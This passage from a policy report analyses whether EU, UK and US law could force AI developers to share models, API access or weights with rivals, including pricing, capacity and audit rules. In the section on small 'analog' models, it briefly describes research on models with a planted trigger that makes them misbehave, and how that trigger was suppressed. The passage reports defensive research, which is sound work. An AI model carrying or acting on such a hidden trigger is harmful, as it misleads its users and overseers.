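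Article 102 covers abuse by "one or more" companies, so in theory the three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, could be dominant together. They would have to behave like a single supplier, for example because each could quickly detect and punish any departure from a common policy. They seem to compete too hard for that, and separate decisions to refuse the same laboratory would not be enough to show joint dominance.

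The Commission can order a dominant company to supply a competitor without first going to court. The company can appeal, but it must comply in the meantime unless a judge suspends the order.

### When a dominant company must supply a rival

The basic conditions come from *Magill* (1995). Broadcasters in Ireland and the UK each published a guide to their own television programmes, and used copyright in the listings to stop a publisher called Magill from selling a combined weekly guide. The EU's highest court upheld an order to license the listings. In *Bronner* (1998), the European Court of Justice set out what had made the refusal abusive:

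1. The listings were indispensable, because nobody could produce a combined guide without them.
2. The refusal was likely to exclude all competition in the market for weekly guides.
3. It prevented the appearance of a new product that consumers might want.
4. The broadcasters had no objective justification.

The third condition applies where the owner relies on intellectual property. In *Bronner*, the publisher of the Austrian daily *Der Standard* wanted to pay for access to the country's only nationwide home-delivery scheme for newspapers, which belonged to a much larger competitor, Mediaprint. The Court found no abuse, because the publisher could use the post, shops and kiosks, even if they were less convenient. The publisher could not rely on its own small circulation, because it had to show that a second scheme would be uneconomic even for newspapers selling as many copies as Mediaprint's.

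To meet this test, a university or start-up would have to show that nobody operating on the owner's scale could afford to develop a second research-accelerating model, but several companies already have one. Showing that its own budget is too small would not be enough.

In *IMS Health* (2004), the European Court of Justice considered whether a company that reported medicine sales in Germany had to let a competitor use its copyrighted map of 1,860 sales areas, which its customers had come to rely on. The Court held that an applicant for a licence must intend to offer new products or services, not simply duplicate the owner's. It also held that the owner need never have sold the input separately, as long as one can identify a potential or even hypothetical market for it. A developer therefore could not defeat a claim merely by saying that it had never put its internal model on sale.

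In *Microsoft* (2007), a lower EU court relaxed two of the conditions. Microsoft had refused to give competing makers of server software the information their products needed to work smoothly with Windows. The court held that a refusal could be unlawful if it eliminated effective competition, even if a few rivals survived in marginal positions. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Court of First Instance*, it also interpreted the new-product condition more broadly than earlier judgments had. The court accepted that a refusal could meet this condition by holding back technical development. Under that approach, a rival laboratory could argue that access would let it build a better model, and would not need to invent a new category of product.

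Microsoft also argued that intellectual property rights justified its refusal. IP-Watch's *EU Microsoft Judgment Sparks IP Law Debate* (2007) reports that the court rejected this argument because accepting it would have made the earlier case law ineffective, and that the court found Microsoft had not shown that disclosure would reduce its incentive to innovate. The court was willing to treat trade secrets like other intellectual property. A developer could therefore insist on the new-product condition for weights and training methods even if copyright does not protect them, but it could not refuse merely because they were secret.

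### Android Auto and models sold through an API

The Court of Justice made some claims much easier in a February 2025 ruling on Google's Android Auto, which lets drivers use smartphone apps on a car's built-in screen. Google had given outside developers templates for making media and messaging apps compatible, but not navigation apps. In 2018, the energy company Enel X asked Google to make JuicePass, its app for finding and booking electric-car charging points, work with Android Auto. Google refused, citing security and the cost of creating a new template. Italy's competition authority fined Google about €102 million.

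JuicePass still worked on the phone itself, so Android Auto was not indispensable. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) explains that Google's refusal of access could still be an abuse of dominance. Indispensability is not required if a dominant company developed a platform for others to use as well as itself, and access would make the applicant's product more attractive to consumers. The *Bronner* test, which requires indispensability, protects a company's incentive to build something for its own use. Requiring access to a platform that is already open to others does not fundamentally change the business model behind it.

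Because Anthropic built its API for outside customers, OpenAI could have argued in August 2025 that, if Anthropic were dominant, it needed to show only that losing Claude was capable of hindering competition. The Commission would not have needed to define precisely the market where that harm might occur. Castillo de la Torre (2025), a director in the Commission's legal service, adds in a personal presentation, *Android Auto (C-233/23)*, that European authorities have in the past treated a decision to stop supplying a customer as suspicious.

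Anthropic would probably reply that it had opened Claude for ordinary applications but never for building competing models. In Chillin'Competition's *Case C-233/23, Android Auto (III)* (2025), the legal scholar Pablo Ibáñez Colomo reads the judgment broadly, arguing that once a company opens its platform for one potential use, indispensability no longer matters for other uses either. The facts of the case support his reading, since Google had opened Android Auto to some kinds of app but not to the kind that Enel X wanted to offer. A request to use Fable without its filter on AI research looks similar.

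A request for Claude's weights is different because the rival would want the product itself, when Anthropic had offered outsiders only the means to use it. Ibáñez Colomo considers it unsettled whether *Bronner* would still protect an operating system that is open to app developers but not licensed to makers of other devices. The rival would be in much the same position as those device makers.

The applicant also needs what the Court calls "tangible evidence" that the refusal could harm competition, and any doubt benefits the dominant company. Arnold & Porter's *The CJEU’s Preliminary Ruling on Art. 102 TFEU in Alphabet and Google* (2025) notes that an app's success without access does not by itself disprove harm, but may be evidence against it. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 soon after it lost access to Claude would weaken its case. A smaller laboratory that relied on Claude for most of its programming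 could offer better evidence by comparing the speed of its research before and after losing access.

Timing may help such a laboratory. Conventus Law's *Italy* reports that in October 2025 Italy's highest administrative court upheld the finding against Google but ordered the authority to recalculate the fine. Android Auto had excluded JuicePass throughout 2020 and in early 2021, when sales of electric cars were growing quickly, and this was likely to limit the app's ability to build a user base. A few months without the best model could similarly hinder an AI company, but only if the available substitutes were clearly worse.

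### Models that never leave the company

*Bronner* still makes it hard to force a developer to share a model that it built for its own use and has not shared with others. Tech Policy Press' *Interoperability in the EU* quotes a 2023 judgment about a Baltic railway, which limited the *Bronner* conditions to infrastructure developed for the owner's business and reserved for its own use. A rival seeking such a model would have to prove that the model was indispensable. It would probably fail, as it probably would under the American essential-facilities doctrine.

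The position is less clear for a model that a developer intends to sell later. Castillo de la Torre points out that the Court's test concerns the company's purpose when it decided to develop the platform. Anthropic, for example, had Mythos 5.2 working weeks before its release but presumably always meant to sell it, so a rival could argue that Anthropic had not built it solely for internal use. But the Court allows companies a reasonable time to make a product available, and testing a model before release would surely count as a reason for delay.

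Early access for selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, raises a similar question about when a model becomes open to others. The distinction between internal and open models also gives a dominant developer a reason to withhold its strongest research model from all customers from the start, because giving some customers access could make it harder to refuse the rest.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

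The Commission has already applied this reasoning to AI companies, though in a case about access to users. On October 15, 2025, Meta barred competing general-purpose AI assistants from the API that businesses use to communicate with customers on WhatsApp. This left Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, as the only one available on WhatsApp. In March 2026, Meta readmitted the others for a fee.

The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the ban as a refusal of access to infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties", and treats the fee as a ban in practice. On June 9 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before the ban. To do this, it had to find only an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. It has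 not yet decided whether Meta broke the law. If Meta disobeys the order, it could face daily penalties and a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover.

According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the order lasts up to three years, and the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them. Slaughter and May, the law firm representing Meta, says Meta appealed in August. The competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, said that half of the complainants were American AI companies (European Commission, 2026).

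A laboratory cut off from an API could ask for the same kind of order. It would have to pay for access, as it did before, but the Commission could restore the old price and conditions instead of devising new ones. The order against Meta came almost eight months after the ban. That is much faster than the remedies in the American search case, but too slow to prevent a head start of a few weeks.

Interim orders are rare. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* notes that this was only the second under powers the Commission gained in 2004. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) reports that the Commission had used an interim order in 2001 to make IMS Health license its map of sales areas, but a court suspended the order. Judges may be especially reluctant to allow an interim order to hand over model weights, because nobody could reliably undo the handover if the developer later won.

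### Proving that a refusal is necessary for security

In the Android Auto case, the Court accepted that a company may refuse access that would compromise its platform's integrity or security, or that is technically impossible. The company must prove this. Difficulty or a shortage of staff can justify a delay, but not a permanent refusal. Anthropic could perhaps also justify a delay by showing a shortage of chips, if it allocated the available capacity by objective criteria and did not put competitors last because they were competitors.

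A developer's best security argument for refusing API access would be the risk of distillation. It would need evidence that the applicant was likely to distil the model, or that nobody could distinguish the applicant's legitimate requests from attempts at distillation. It would also have to explain why identity checks, volume limits and monitoring would not be enough. Records from the time of the refusal would carry more weight than reasons given after a complaint. According to Castillo de la Torre, failing to respond to a request can itself be evidence that the company had no justification.

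Anthropic's fear of speeding up less careful developers would be harder to use as a justification. It concerns what a rival might build, whereas the Court referred to the security of the platform. In *Hilti* (1991), a maker of nail guns argued that it had discouraged the use of competitors' nails because they were unsafe. The court answered that public authorities enforce safety laws, and that a dominant company should not act on its own initiative to eliminate products it considers dangerous.

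A developer could distinguish *Hilti* by showing that existing laws did not cover the danger, or that officials could act only after the harm was done. It would probably need test results showing what the model enabled, and information about the particular applicant's safeguards. A blanket refusal to supply competitors would be hard to defend on this basis, particularly if the developer gave vetted outsiders access to similarly dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity. Security would be a much stronger reason to withhold weights than to refuse API access.

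### What fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms mean

A duty to supply has little effect if the owner can charge whatever it likes. European orders and statutes therefore often require fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. This requirement limits the owner's bargaining power without fixing a price, and lets a court compare the terms on offer with those for similar products or customers.

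After ordering Microsoft to disclose its server information, the Commission fined it €899 million for charging too much for that information. A court reduced the fine to €860 million in 2012 but agreed that Microsoft could charge only for the innovation in its technology, not for the ability to work with its dominant product. By analogy, a dominant AI developer could probably charge for a useful model, but not add a premium because the buyer threatened its market position.

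Non-discriminatory terms can still differ between customers. In *Unwired Planet v. Huawei* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a patent owner that had promised FRAND terms did not have to give every licensee the lowest price it had given anyone. A developer might therefore give discounts for large volumes or charge more for faster service. It would have trouble justifying charging a competitor more than other customers for the same service.

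In the Android Auto case, the Court likewise allowed Google to ask for a "fair and proportionate" contribution that covered the cost of the work and left it an appropriate benefit.

### The Digital Markets Act

Meta was already subject to the Digital Markets Act (DMA) for WhatsApp, but the Commission used Article 102 to protect the AI assistants. The DMA imposes fixed duties on large platforms, called gatekeepers, without requiring proof of dominance or abuse. It covers ten types of service, including search engines, social networks, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing.

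The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets both a financial test and a user test. To meet the financial test, the company must have had annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years or have a market value of at least €75 billion, and it must offer the service in at least three member states. To meet the user test, the service must have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years. A company can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a company that doesn't meet these thresholds after an investigation. A designated gatekeeper has six months to comply.

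Anthropic and OpenAI are worth far more than €75 billion, but AI models are not one of the ten listed types. The duties that come closest to access duties concern other products:

| Gatekeeper's service | Duty | Possible benefit to an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system or virtual assistant | Let others connect to the same features as the gatekeeper's own services, free of charge | Its assistant could use the phone functions that the gatekeeper's assistant uses |
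| Search engine | Share ranking, query, click and view data with other search engines on FRAND terms | It could improve a competing search service |
| App store, search engine or social network | Give business users FRAND conditions of access | It could reach customers on fairer terms |
| Messaging service | Let other messaging services exchange messages with it | Little, unless it ran a messaging service |

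In January 2026 the Commission opened two proceedings to specify what Google must do under the first two of these duties. One concerns the Android features that Gemini uses, and the other covers search data and whether AI chatbot providers can receive it. Neither would entitle a competitor to use Gemini for its own research.

The Commission published its first review of the DMA in April 2026. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU’s First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* reports that many respondents wanted to extend the DMA's duties to AI and cloud computing, but that the Commission chose to focus on enforcing the existing rules. The review created no category for generative AI, and the Commission had not designated any virtual assistant. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated economic power, criticised the lack of concrete measures on AI. It wants the Commission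 to designate dominant AI assistants immediately and to investigate whether foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) need their own category.

Designating ChatGPT as a virtual assistant would mainly help companies that want to offer services through it. A travel company might gain the right to connect its booking system on the same terms as OpenAI's own services. A laboratory that wanted GPT to debug its training code would gain little, because the duty to offer access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms does not cover virtual assistants.

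Cloud computing offers another possible route, since customers can reach some models through large cloud platforms. CADE Project's *European Commission says Digital Markets Act enters more difficult enforcement phase* describes three investigations into cloud services, two of them about possible designations. One could argue that selling a model through an API is a cloud service. Even then, the existing duties would mostly help customers leave or move their data, and the Open Markets Institute thinks the Commission must adapt them before they can work for cloud providers. A right to use a closed model would need new legislation.

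### The UK's digital markets regime

The UK has its own prohibition on abuse of dominance, and its courts may consider the Android Auto judgment but do not have to follow it. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gives the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) a more flexible power. The CMA can designate a large company as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity, then write rules for that company.

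The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 does not limit designation to a list of services, so the supply of AI models could qualify. To be designated, a company must have global turnover above £25 billion or UK turnover above £1 billion, as well as substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. The Competition and Markets Authority must look at least five years ahead when it assesses market power, which would be difficult in a business where the leading supplier has changed within the past two years.

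After designating a developer, the CMA could require it to trade on fair and reasonable terms, stop discriminating against certain customers, or make its products work with others. It could also make a separate order to remedy an adverse effect on competition. The CMA could use these powers to require continued API access and perhaps to ban competing-use clauses. An order to transfer weights would go much further, and the CMA would have to show that it was proportionate.

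If the developer broke one of the rules, it could defend its conduct by proving that the benefits to users outweighed the harm to competition and could not have been achieved another way. Preventing the theft of a dangerous model might count as such a benefit if no milder precaution would work.

The CMA made its first designations in October 2025, covering Google's general search service and the mobile platforms of Apple and Google. The search designation includes the AI-generated summaries in Google's results but not the Gemini assistant. None of these designations covers the sale of access to an AI model.

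### Information rights under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose information, but it does not give competitors or researchers a right to use those models. Developers must publish a summary of their training data. Companies that build a model into their own products are entitled to documentation of its abilities and limits, subject to protection for trade secrets. The documentation helps companies that already have access to a model, but the Act does not oblige the developer to accept a company as a customer.

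To check compliance or investigate serious risks, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model through an API or other technical means, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. Officials and experts must keep what they learn confidential, so a rival could not use an inspection to obtain training methods.

A voluntary code of practice under the Act also commits its signatories to giving some independent evaluators access to their most capable models. An academic group might be able to test a model for dangerous behaviour this way, but it could not insist on using the model to build its own. The developer would also still have a large say in who the evaluators were.

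## Proposed laws that would require equal treatment

A nondiscrimination statute could apply to a developer that has no monopoly or dominant market position, so a laboratory seeking equal treatment might not have to prove market power, the hardest part of a competition case. *AI Neutrality*, a Vanderbilt paper from January 2026, includes a detailed sample statute for AI models. Some bills now before Congress use similar language about access and equal treatment, but they mostly concern online platforms.

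### The neutrality rule

Ramzanali and Rajan modelled their central sentence on section 202 of the Communications Act of 1934, which forbids telephone companies to discriminate unreasonably between customers. Their rule would bind anyone who offers a foundation model across state or national borders, and any company that controls such a provider. It sets no minimum size or market share for these companies. Their definition of a foundation model is broad enough to include a spam filter, so Congress would presumably narrow it.

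The rule would cover price, speed, reliability, model versions, discounts, free trials and usage limits. A provider could still sell different tiers of service at different prices. It would break the law only if it discriminated unjustly or unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers, a phrase the sample text does not define.

The text would also ban providers from charging customers for switching to another model, using an application company's private business data to compete with it, or favouring affiliated companies when computing power is short. Providers would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service.

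Affiliated companies include those that the provider owns, has invested in or works with as a partner, and those that have invested in the provider. A product team or research group inside the provider probably does not count as a customer. However, one clause forbids giving an unreasonable advantage to "any particular person or class of persons", without mentioning customers, and a rival could argue that a developer's researchers are such a class. A court might well reject that argument, because the rest of the provision is about how a provider treats its customers.

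A provider could refuse companies controlled by a foreign adversary, and companies on US sanctions, export-control or national-security lists. Ramzanali and Rajan also meant to let providers act against fraud, illegal activity and security incidents, but they made a drafting error in that exception. They wrote that the law does not *require* a provider to protect against fraud, when they should have written that it does not *prevent* a provider from doing so.

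The list has no exception for competing use, a shortage of chips, or the fear that a rival will build something dangerous. A provider that refused service for one of those reasons would have to persuade a court that its refusal was reasonable. Distillation through false accounts would count as deceptive activity. That exception would probably not cover a customer who paid openly and then trained a model on the outputs, unless a law like the BLADE Act made distillation illegal.

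Ramzanali and Rajan leave the choice of enforcer to Congress. They suggest the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Federal Communications Commission or a new digital regulator, possibly with lawsuits by states and private companies. The FTC could also try to make such a rule under its existing powers over unfair competition, though they expect any attempt to end up in court.

### The rule applied to three requests

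Suppose a start-up's coding tool runs on Claude and competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. Under the neutrality rule, Anthropic could not cut the start-up off, slow its service or charge it more than other coding companies merely because it competes. Ramzanali and Rajan write that the rule would have prevented the Windsurf cut-off. Anthropic would probably have replied that a company about to join OpenAI was not similarly situated to an independent one.

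The start-up would find it harder to demand the same treatment as Claude Code itself. If Claude Code belonged to a subsidiary that bought tokens from Anthropic, the subsidiary would be an affiliated customer and the start-up could ask for its price. A provider can avoid that comparison by keeping the application inside the company. The start-up's survival could depend on this difference in treatment. If Anthropic charged $100 a month for a coding subscription, and a typical subscriber used tokens that would cost the start-up $150, the start-up would lose $50 a month on a typical subscriber by matching the price, even though it paid no more for tokens than any other outside customer.

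A rival developer that wants help with pretraining would get different results from different models. Anthropic does not filter AI research in Opus 5, so a university can use that model to debug pretraining code, but the competing-use clause forbids a rival from doing the same. The rival would have a good claim if a court compared customers by what they buy, but if the court compared them by purpose, Anthropic could argue that a company building a competitor to Claude is not like a university.

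The rule's supporters allow for Anthropic's reading. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue that a provider should have no right to drop a customer for competing with it in "other areas". Their examples from AI are applications such as coding tools, not rival models. The sample statute, however, has no such limit. It defines an AI application but never uses the term in its rules.

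The same rival could not show that it was treated worse than other outside customers of Fable, because the filter on AI research applies to all of them. It would need to compare itself with Anthropic's own researchers.

A model that its developer has never offered through an API raises the same difficulty. The rule binds a developer that sells other models, and it covers "version availability", but if no customer has the model, no customer has been favoured. Once a selected partner gets the model, other customers might have a claim. A small browser company might have claimed the early access to Mythos that Google had under Project Glasswing, and Anthropic would have relied on the security exception. METR's unpaid use of Mythos 5.2 is harder to classify because the text does not define "customer". The statute would not apply to a company that offered no models at all.

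Congress could change the result for both Fable and the unreleased model by specifying in the law that the developer's own research counts as a customer. Ramzanali and Rajan's stated principle would support that addition because it includes the provider's "own uses". The addition would bring a rule about fair dealing between customers close to a duty to supply models that have never been on sale.

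### Two Senate bills about platforms

S. 5051, the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, would let consumers send AI agents of their choice to large online platforms to shop or manage their accounts, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, gives the example of an Amazon customer who prefers an independent agent to Amazon's own Alexa. The bill's title suggests a right to use AI models, but both sources describe a right to use agents on platforms. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the bill on July 21, 2026, and it is now before the Senate Commerce Committee.

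An AI service could itself be one of these platforms. Warner's June discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), includes consumer AI services with more than 50 million U.S. customers or subscribers, and ChatGPT probably has that many. A ChatGPT user could then have another company's agent operate her account. The agent would have no more rights than she does, so it could not reach an unreleased model or remove a filter. A laboratory might try to use such agents to collect answers automatically, which OpenAI's consumer terms forbid, but OpenAI could limit or charge for heavy use.

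The *American Innovation and Choice Online Act*, which U.S. Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar reintroduced in June 2026, comes closer in one respect. It would forbid the largest platforms to "restrict, impede, or unreasonably delay" a business user's access to features that the platform's own competing products can use. The operative text of the neutrality statute makes no such comparison with the provider's own products.

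The bill has no exemption for AI, but few developers would meet its size tests. It applies only to platforms whose owners average at least $175 billion in annual revenue over two years. Anthropic's annualised revenue in June was nearly $50 billion, less than a third of that. Under earlier versions of the bill, a company could also qualify on stock market value alone. According to the Miami Herald's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition*, that threshold was $550 billion, so a highly valued AI company could have qualified with far less revenue.

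Google's parent company easily passes the revenue test. A platform must also reach 34% of Americans over the age of 12 each month (roughly 95 million people) or have an equivalent share of households as subscribers. The Gemini assistant might meet this threshold, since the bill adds together the users of similar platforms under the same owner. One could argue that the Gemini API counts as a similar platform. A company that sells an application built on Gemini could then ask for the features that Google's own applications use.

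A rival laboratory would still have trouble relying on the bill. It protects companies that use a platform to sell or provide products or to reach customers, and a laboratory that uses Gemini to debug its training code does none of these things. The bill also states that it does not require anyone to divulge or license trade secrets, a provision that would protect weights and training methods.

The bill's rules on evidence and speed would suit an AI access law better than its coverage would. A platform could defend a restriction on safety or security grounds only with clear and convincing evidence, and only if it had recorded its reasons by the time it acted. A developer whose documents described a filter as a "competitive use" safeguard would find that defence hard to make. Courts could order access for up to 120 days while a case was pending, and would aim to decide cases brought by the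 federal government within a year. However, the FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general would enforce the bill, not the excluded company.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an earlier version in 2022, but the full Senate never passed it. Replit, which makes an AI coding tool that depends on other companies' models, has endorsed the new version. More than 30 organisations oppose it, partly because it would apply without proof of market power.

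### Safety bills and the states

Three bills, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would regulate frontier developers directly. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

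None of the duties that Hashim and colleagues describe would require a developer to share anything with another developer. The FRONTIER Act would go furthest in giving outsiders access to a company's files. Cybersecurity Dive reports that under the version introduced in July, licensed auditors would get "sufficient access to company materials" and report to a federal AI standards centre. A rival could not use those audits to obtain the model.

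A licensing system could lengthen a developer's head start if it required approval to release a model but not to use it internally. The developer's researchers could work with the model while customers waited for the government's decision. Congress would also have to decide which law prevails when an equal-treatment law requires a developer to supply a model and the licensing law forbids its release.

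The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would have the FTC set requirements for publishing information about training data and algorithms. Rivals might learn something from these disclosures, but the bill would not give them a right to use a model.

States could act before Congress does. Ramzanali and Rajan point to California, which passed its own net neutrality law in 2018 after federal regulators repealed the federal rules, and a federal appeals court refused to block it in 2022. Ramzanali and Wheeler urge state legislatures to adopt neutrality rules for AI, although they name no such state bill. A law in one large state could have a wide effect, because a provider may find it easier to treat all its American customers alike than to treat Californians separately. None of the three federal safety bills would override stronger state laws.

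### Releasing a small version of each model

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a narrower proposal. They argue that any laboratory releasing a frontier model should also publish the weights of a small, much weaker "analog" model. The laboratory would train the analog on the same data with the same objectives, then improve it by distillation from the large model. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many weights as the original. If the original had one trillion weights, the analog would have 5 to 50 billion, few enough for a university to run it.

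The developer would have to publish the analog under a permissive licence within one to three months of releasing the large model. It would also have to supply a general description of the training data and either training scripts or equivalent documentation. National AI safety institutes could audit compliance. The scheme would be voluntary in its first year and compulsory after that.

The case for this rests on safety research. If researchers can correct a small model's behaviour and then transfer the correction to a large one, they can do useful work without the large one. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment on models with a planted trigger that made them misbehave. Researchers suppressed the behaviour in a model with half a billion weights by adjusting its internal calculations. When they adapted the adjustment for models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, the trigger's success rate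 fell from about 100% to under 5%.

The larger models in that experiment were three to six times the size of the smallest. Under the proposal, the frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behaviour may appear only in the largest models.

Upadhyay and colleagues' cost estimate also looks low. They calculate that a developer could produce and host an analog with 8 billion weights for $92,759, including 5,700 hours of chip time for the initial training. Meta reported using about 1.3 million hours to train its Llama 3 model of the same size on about 15 trillion tokens. At the hourly price in the estimate, Meta's run would cost about $16 million, which a frontier developer could still afford. A developer could save most of this by training on a small sample of its data, but the proposal requires the analog to share the original's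 training data.

Upadhyay and colleagues all work at Martian, an AI company. They intend the analog to be too weak to replace the original commercially, so it would be of little use as a research assistant. A rival might learn more from the training scripts, though developers could keep sensitive details of their training systems secret. The proposal would suit academics who study how training shapes a model's behaviour, a group that Fable's filter serves badly. These academics would get nothing from a model kept for internal use, because the duty begins only when a developer releases the large model.

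### Setting a price

A law that covered research-accelerating models properly would need workable rules on price, capacity, timing and quality. Charging rivals the published price may not be equal treatment, because the developer does not really pay that price for its own researchers' use. For example, OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at published prices. If serving that use costs OpenAI 40% of the price, or $960, a rival would pay two and a half times as much for the same use.

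Making the developer charge its research group the list price would not help, because the company would be paying itself. The fair price depends on whether the developer has spare chips. If it is turning paying customers away, each researcher's use costs it $2,400 in lost sales, so the list price is fair. If chips are idle, the extra cost is closer to $960. A regulator could link the price to the share of capacity in use, but would need reliable figures on that share.

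A model that nobody sells has no list price, so the regulator could start with the running cost and add a contribution to the cost of training. If training cost $2 billion and the developer expected the model to process one quadrillion tokens over its life, the contribution would be $2 per million tokens. If a better model replaced it after half that many tokens, the developer would have needed $4 per million. Because models change every few months, the regulator would often guess wrong. Weights are even harder to price, since copying them costs almost nothing and the buyer pays only once.

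Warner's June draft has a simpler rule for platforms, which would require fees to be reasonably proportional to the "cost, complexity, and risk" of providing access. A company that objected to a fee could ask the FTC to review it. For an AI model, "risk" could cover the cost of watching for distillation, but developers might also try to cite risk to charge competitors more.

### Rationing computing power

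When chips are scarce, a rival with an equal right to buy can still get very little. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an FTC investigation which found that a cloud company had moved a start-up down the queue for leading chips in favour of a large AI developer it partnered with. Their proposed ban on favouring affiliates addresses that case, but would probably let a developer serve its own research first.

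Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and receives requests for 150. The table shows what each group gets if they all share the shortage in proportion to their requests, and what each gets if the developer's researchers are served first.

| Group | Request | Shortage shared by all | Developer's research first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's researchers | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Existing customers | 50 | 33 | 22 |
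| Rival laboratory | 40 | 27 | 18 |

The rival gets 50% more if the rule covers the developer's own research. However, sharing capacity in proportion to requests encourages everyone to ask for more than they need. If the rival asked for 80 units instead of 40, its share would rise from 27 to 42. A regulator could discourage this by making customers pay for all the capacity they request, whether or not they use it. A rich laboratory might still pay for capacity just to keep it from others, so the law would probably also need to limit each customer's share.

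### Allowing a delay

A developer needs some time to test a model before outsiders use it, and an access law would have to limit that time. The three months that Upadhyay and colleagues allow for analogs would be too long for full models. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, dated its safety document for Fable 5.1 September 1, and released Fable 5.2 on November 9, leaving gaps of 84 and 69 days. A rival that always waited 90 days would receive each model after its successor had appeared.

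A shorter limit would be hard to combine with safety testing. Anthropic had Mythos 5.2 running at least 47 days before its release, so a 30-day limit would have forced the company to supply an unfinished version. The law could instead forbid the developer to use a new model on a large scale for research until vetted outsiders could use it too, so that both would wait for the same tests.

Either rule needs a starting date. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and a company could describe a version that hundreds of staff use every day as a mere experiment. A workable test might require developers to report a version once the number of researchers using it, or the computing power they spend on it, passes a set level.

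A developer could also use security checks to delay access. Under Warner's draft, a platform that refused an agent on security grounds would have to give its reasons, report the refusal to the FTC and allow 14 days to fix the problem. The FTC could overrule an arbitrary refusal, but the draft sets no deadline for the FTC to decide. A slow appeal could take up most of the time in which access to an AI model is valuable.

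### Checking for equal quality

A provider could appear to comply while giving outsiders a slower or weaker service. Warner's draft would forbid platforms from changing an interface in ways that unreasonably undermine access, and would require them to offer competing agents a "functionally equivalent" version of what their own agents use. Such rules are hard to enforce even for ordinary software. Goodman notes that European regulators have struggled to make Apple and Meta comply with similar duties under the Digital Markets Act.

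An auditor could test for equal quality by giving the model the same tasks through a customer account and a staff account. The auditor would need many tasks to find a small difference. If the model completed 46% of tasks through the staff account and 26% through the customer account, the auditor would need about 90 tasks on each account to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. If the success rate through the customer account were 41%, the auditor would need more than 1,500 on each.

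A provider might also recognise the auditor's account and give it better service, just as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. The auditor would do better to send its tests through real customers' accounts, mixed in with their normal work. It would also need the provider's records of which version, filters and usage limits applied to each group. The White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. A statute could require those auditors to check equal treatment as well.

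Telecoms regulation offers a way to reduce the need for tests. In 2005 BT, which owned Britain's national telephone network, promised the regulator that its retail business would buy many network services on the same terms and through the same systems as its competitors. BT then had a reason to fix any fault in those systems, since its own staff had to use them.

A developer could likewise have its researchers use new models through the same API as outsiders, with the same filters and limits. This would suit tasks such as writing code and analysing results, but not research that requires altering the model's weights or examining its internal calculations, which an ordinary API does not allow.

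## Emergency powers, compulsory licences and constitutional limits

New access rules would need a vote in Congress, but the US president already has broad powers over what private companies sell and to whom. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president direct industry for national defence. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic.

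### What the Defense Production Act allows

The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* lets the president require a company to accept an order and fill it before its other orders. It also lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Congress added services to the allocation power in 1991, which supports the view that the power covers a model sold through an API.

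The government routinely uses the priority power. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that, for AI, this power would put the government at the front of the queue for API capacity. The government has seldom used the allocation power since the Korean War, when it rationed metals such as copper and aluminium, so courts have had little chance to define its limits.

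Both powers can cover goods that are not for the government's own use, as long as the supply promotes national defence. The Act defines national defence broadly, including emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. In May 2022, after a recall by Abbott Nutrition led to a shortage of infant formula, the president required suppliers to serve formula makers before other customers (White House, *President Biden Announces New Actions to Address Infant Formula Shortage*, 2022). Officials then let two manufacturers put legally binding priority language in their own orders (White House, *President Biden Announces First Two Infant Formula Defense Production Act Authorizations*, 2022).

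A gas shortage in California led to something closer to an access duty. State rules had frozen electric utilities' rates while their wholesale costs rose, according to testimony to the House Financial Services Committee. By January 2001, six suppliers had stopped or were threatening to stop selling gas to Pacific Gas & Electric, a private utility. Oil & Gas Journal's *In final act, Richardson orders gas for PG&E* (2001) reports that the energy secretary ordered 27 companies to supply it. The order covered companies that had sold the utility gas in the previous 30 days, so it worked much like a ban on cutting off existing customers.

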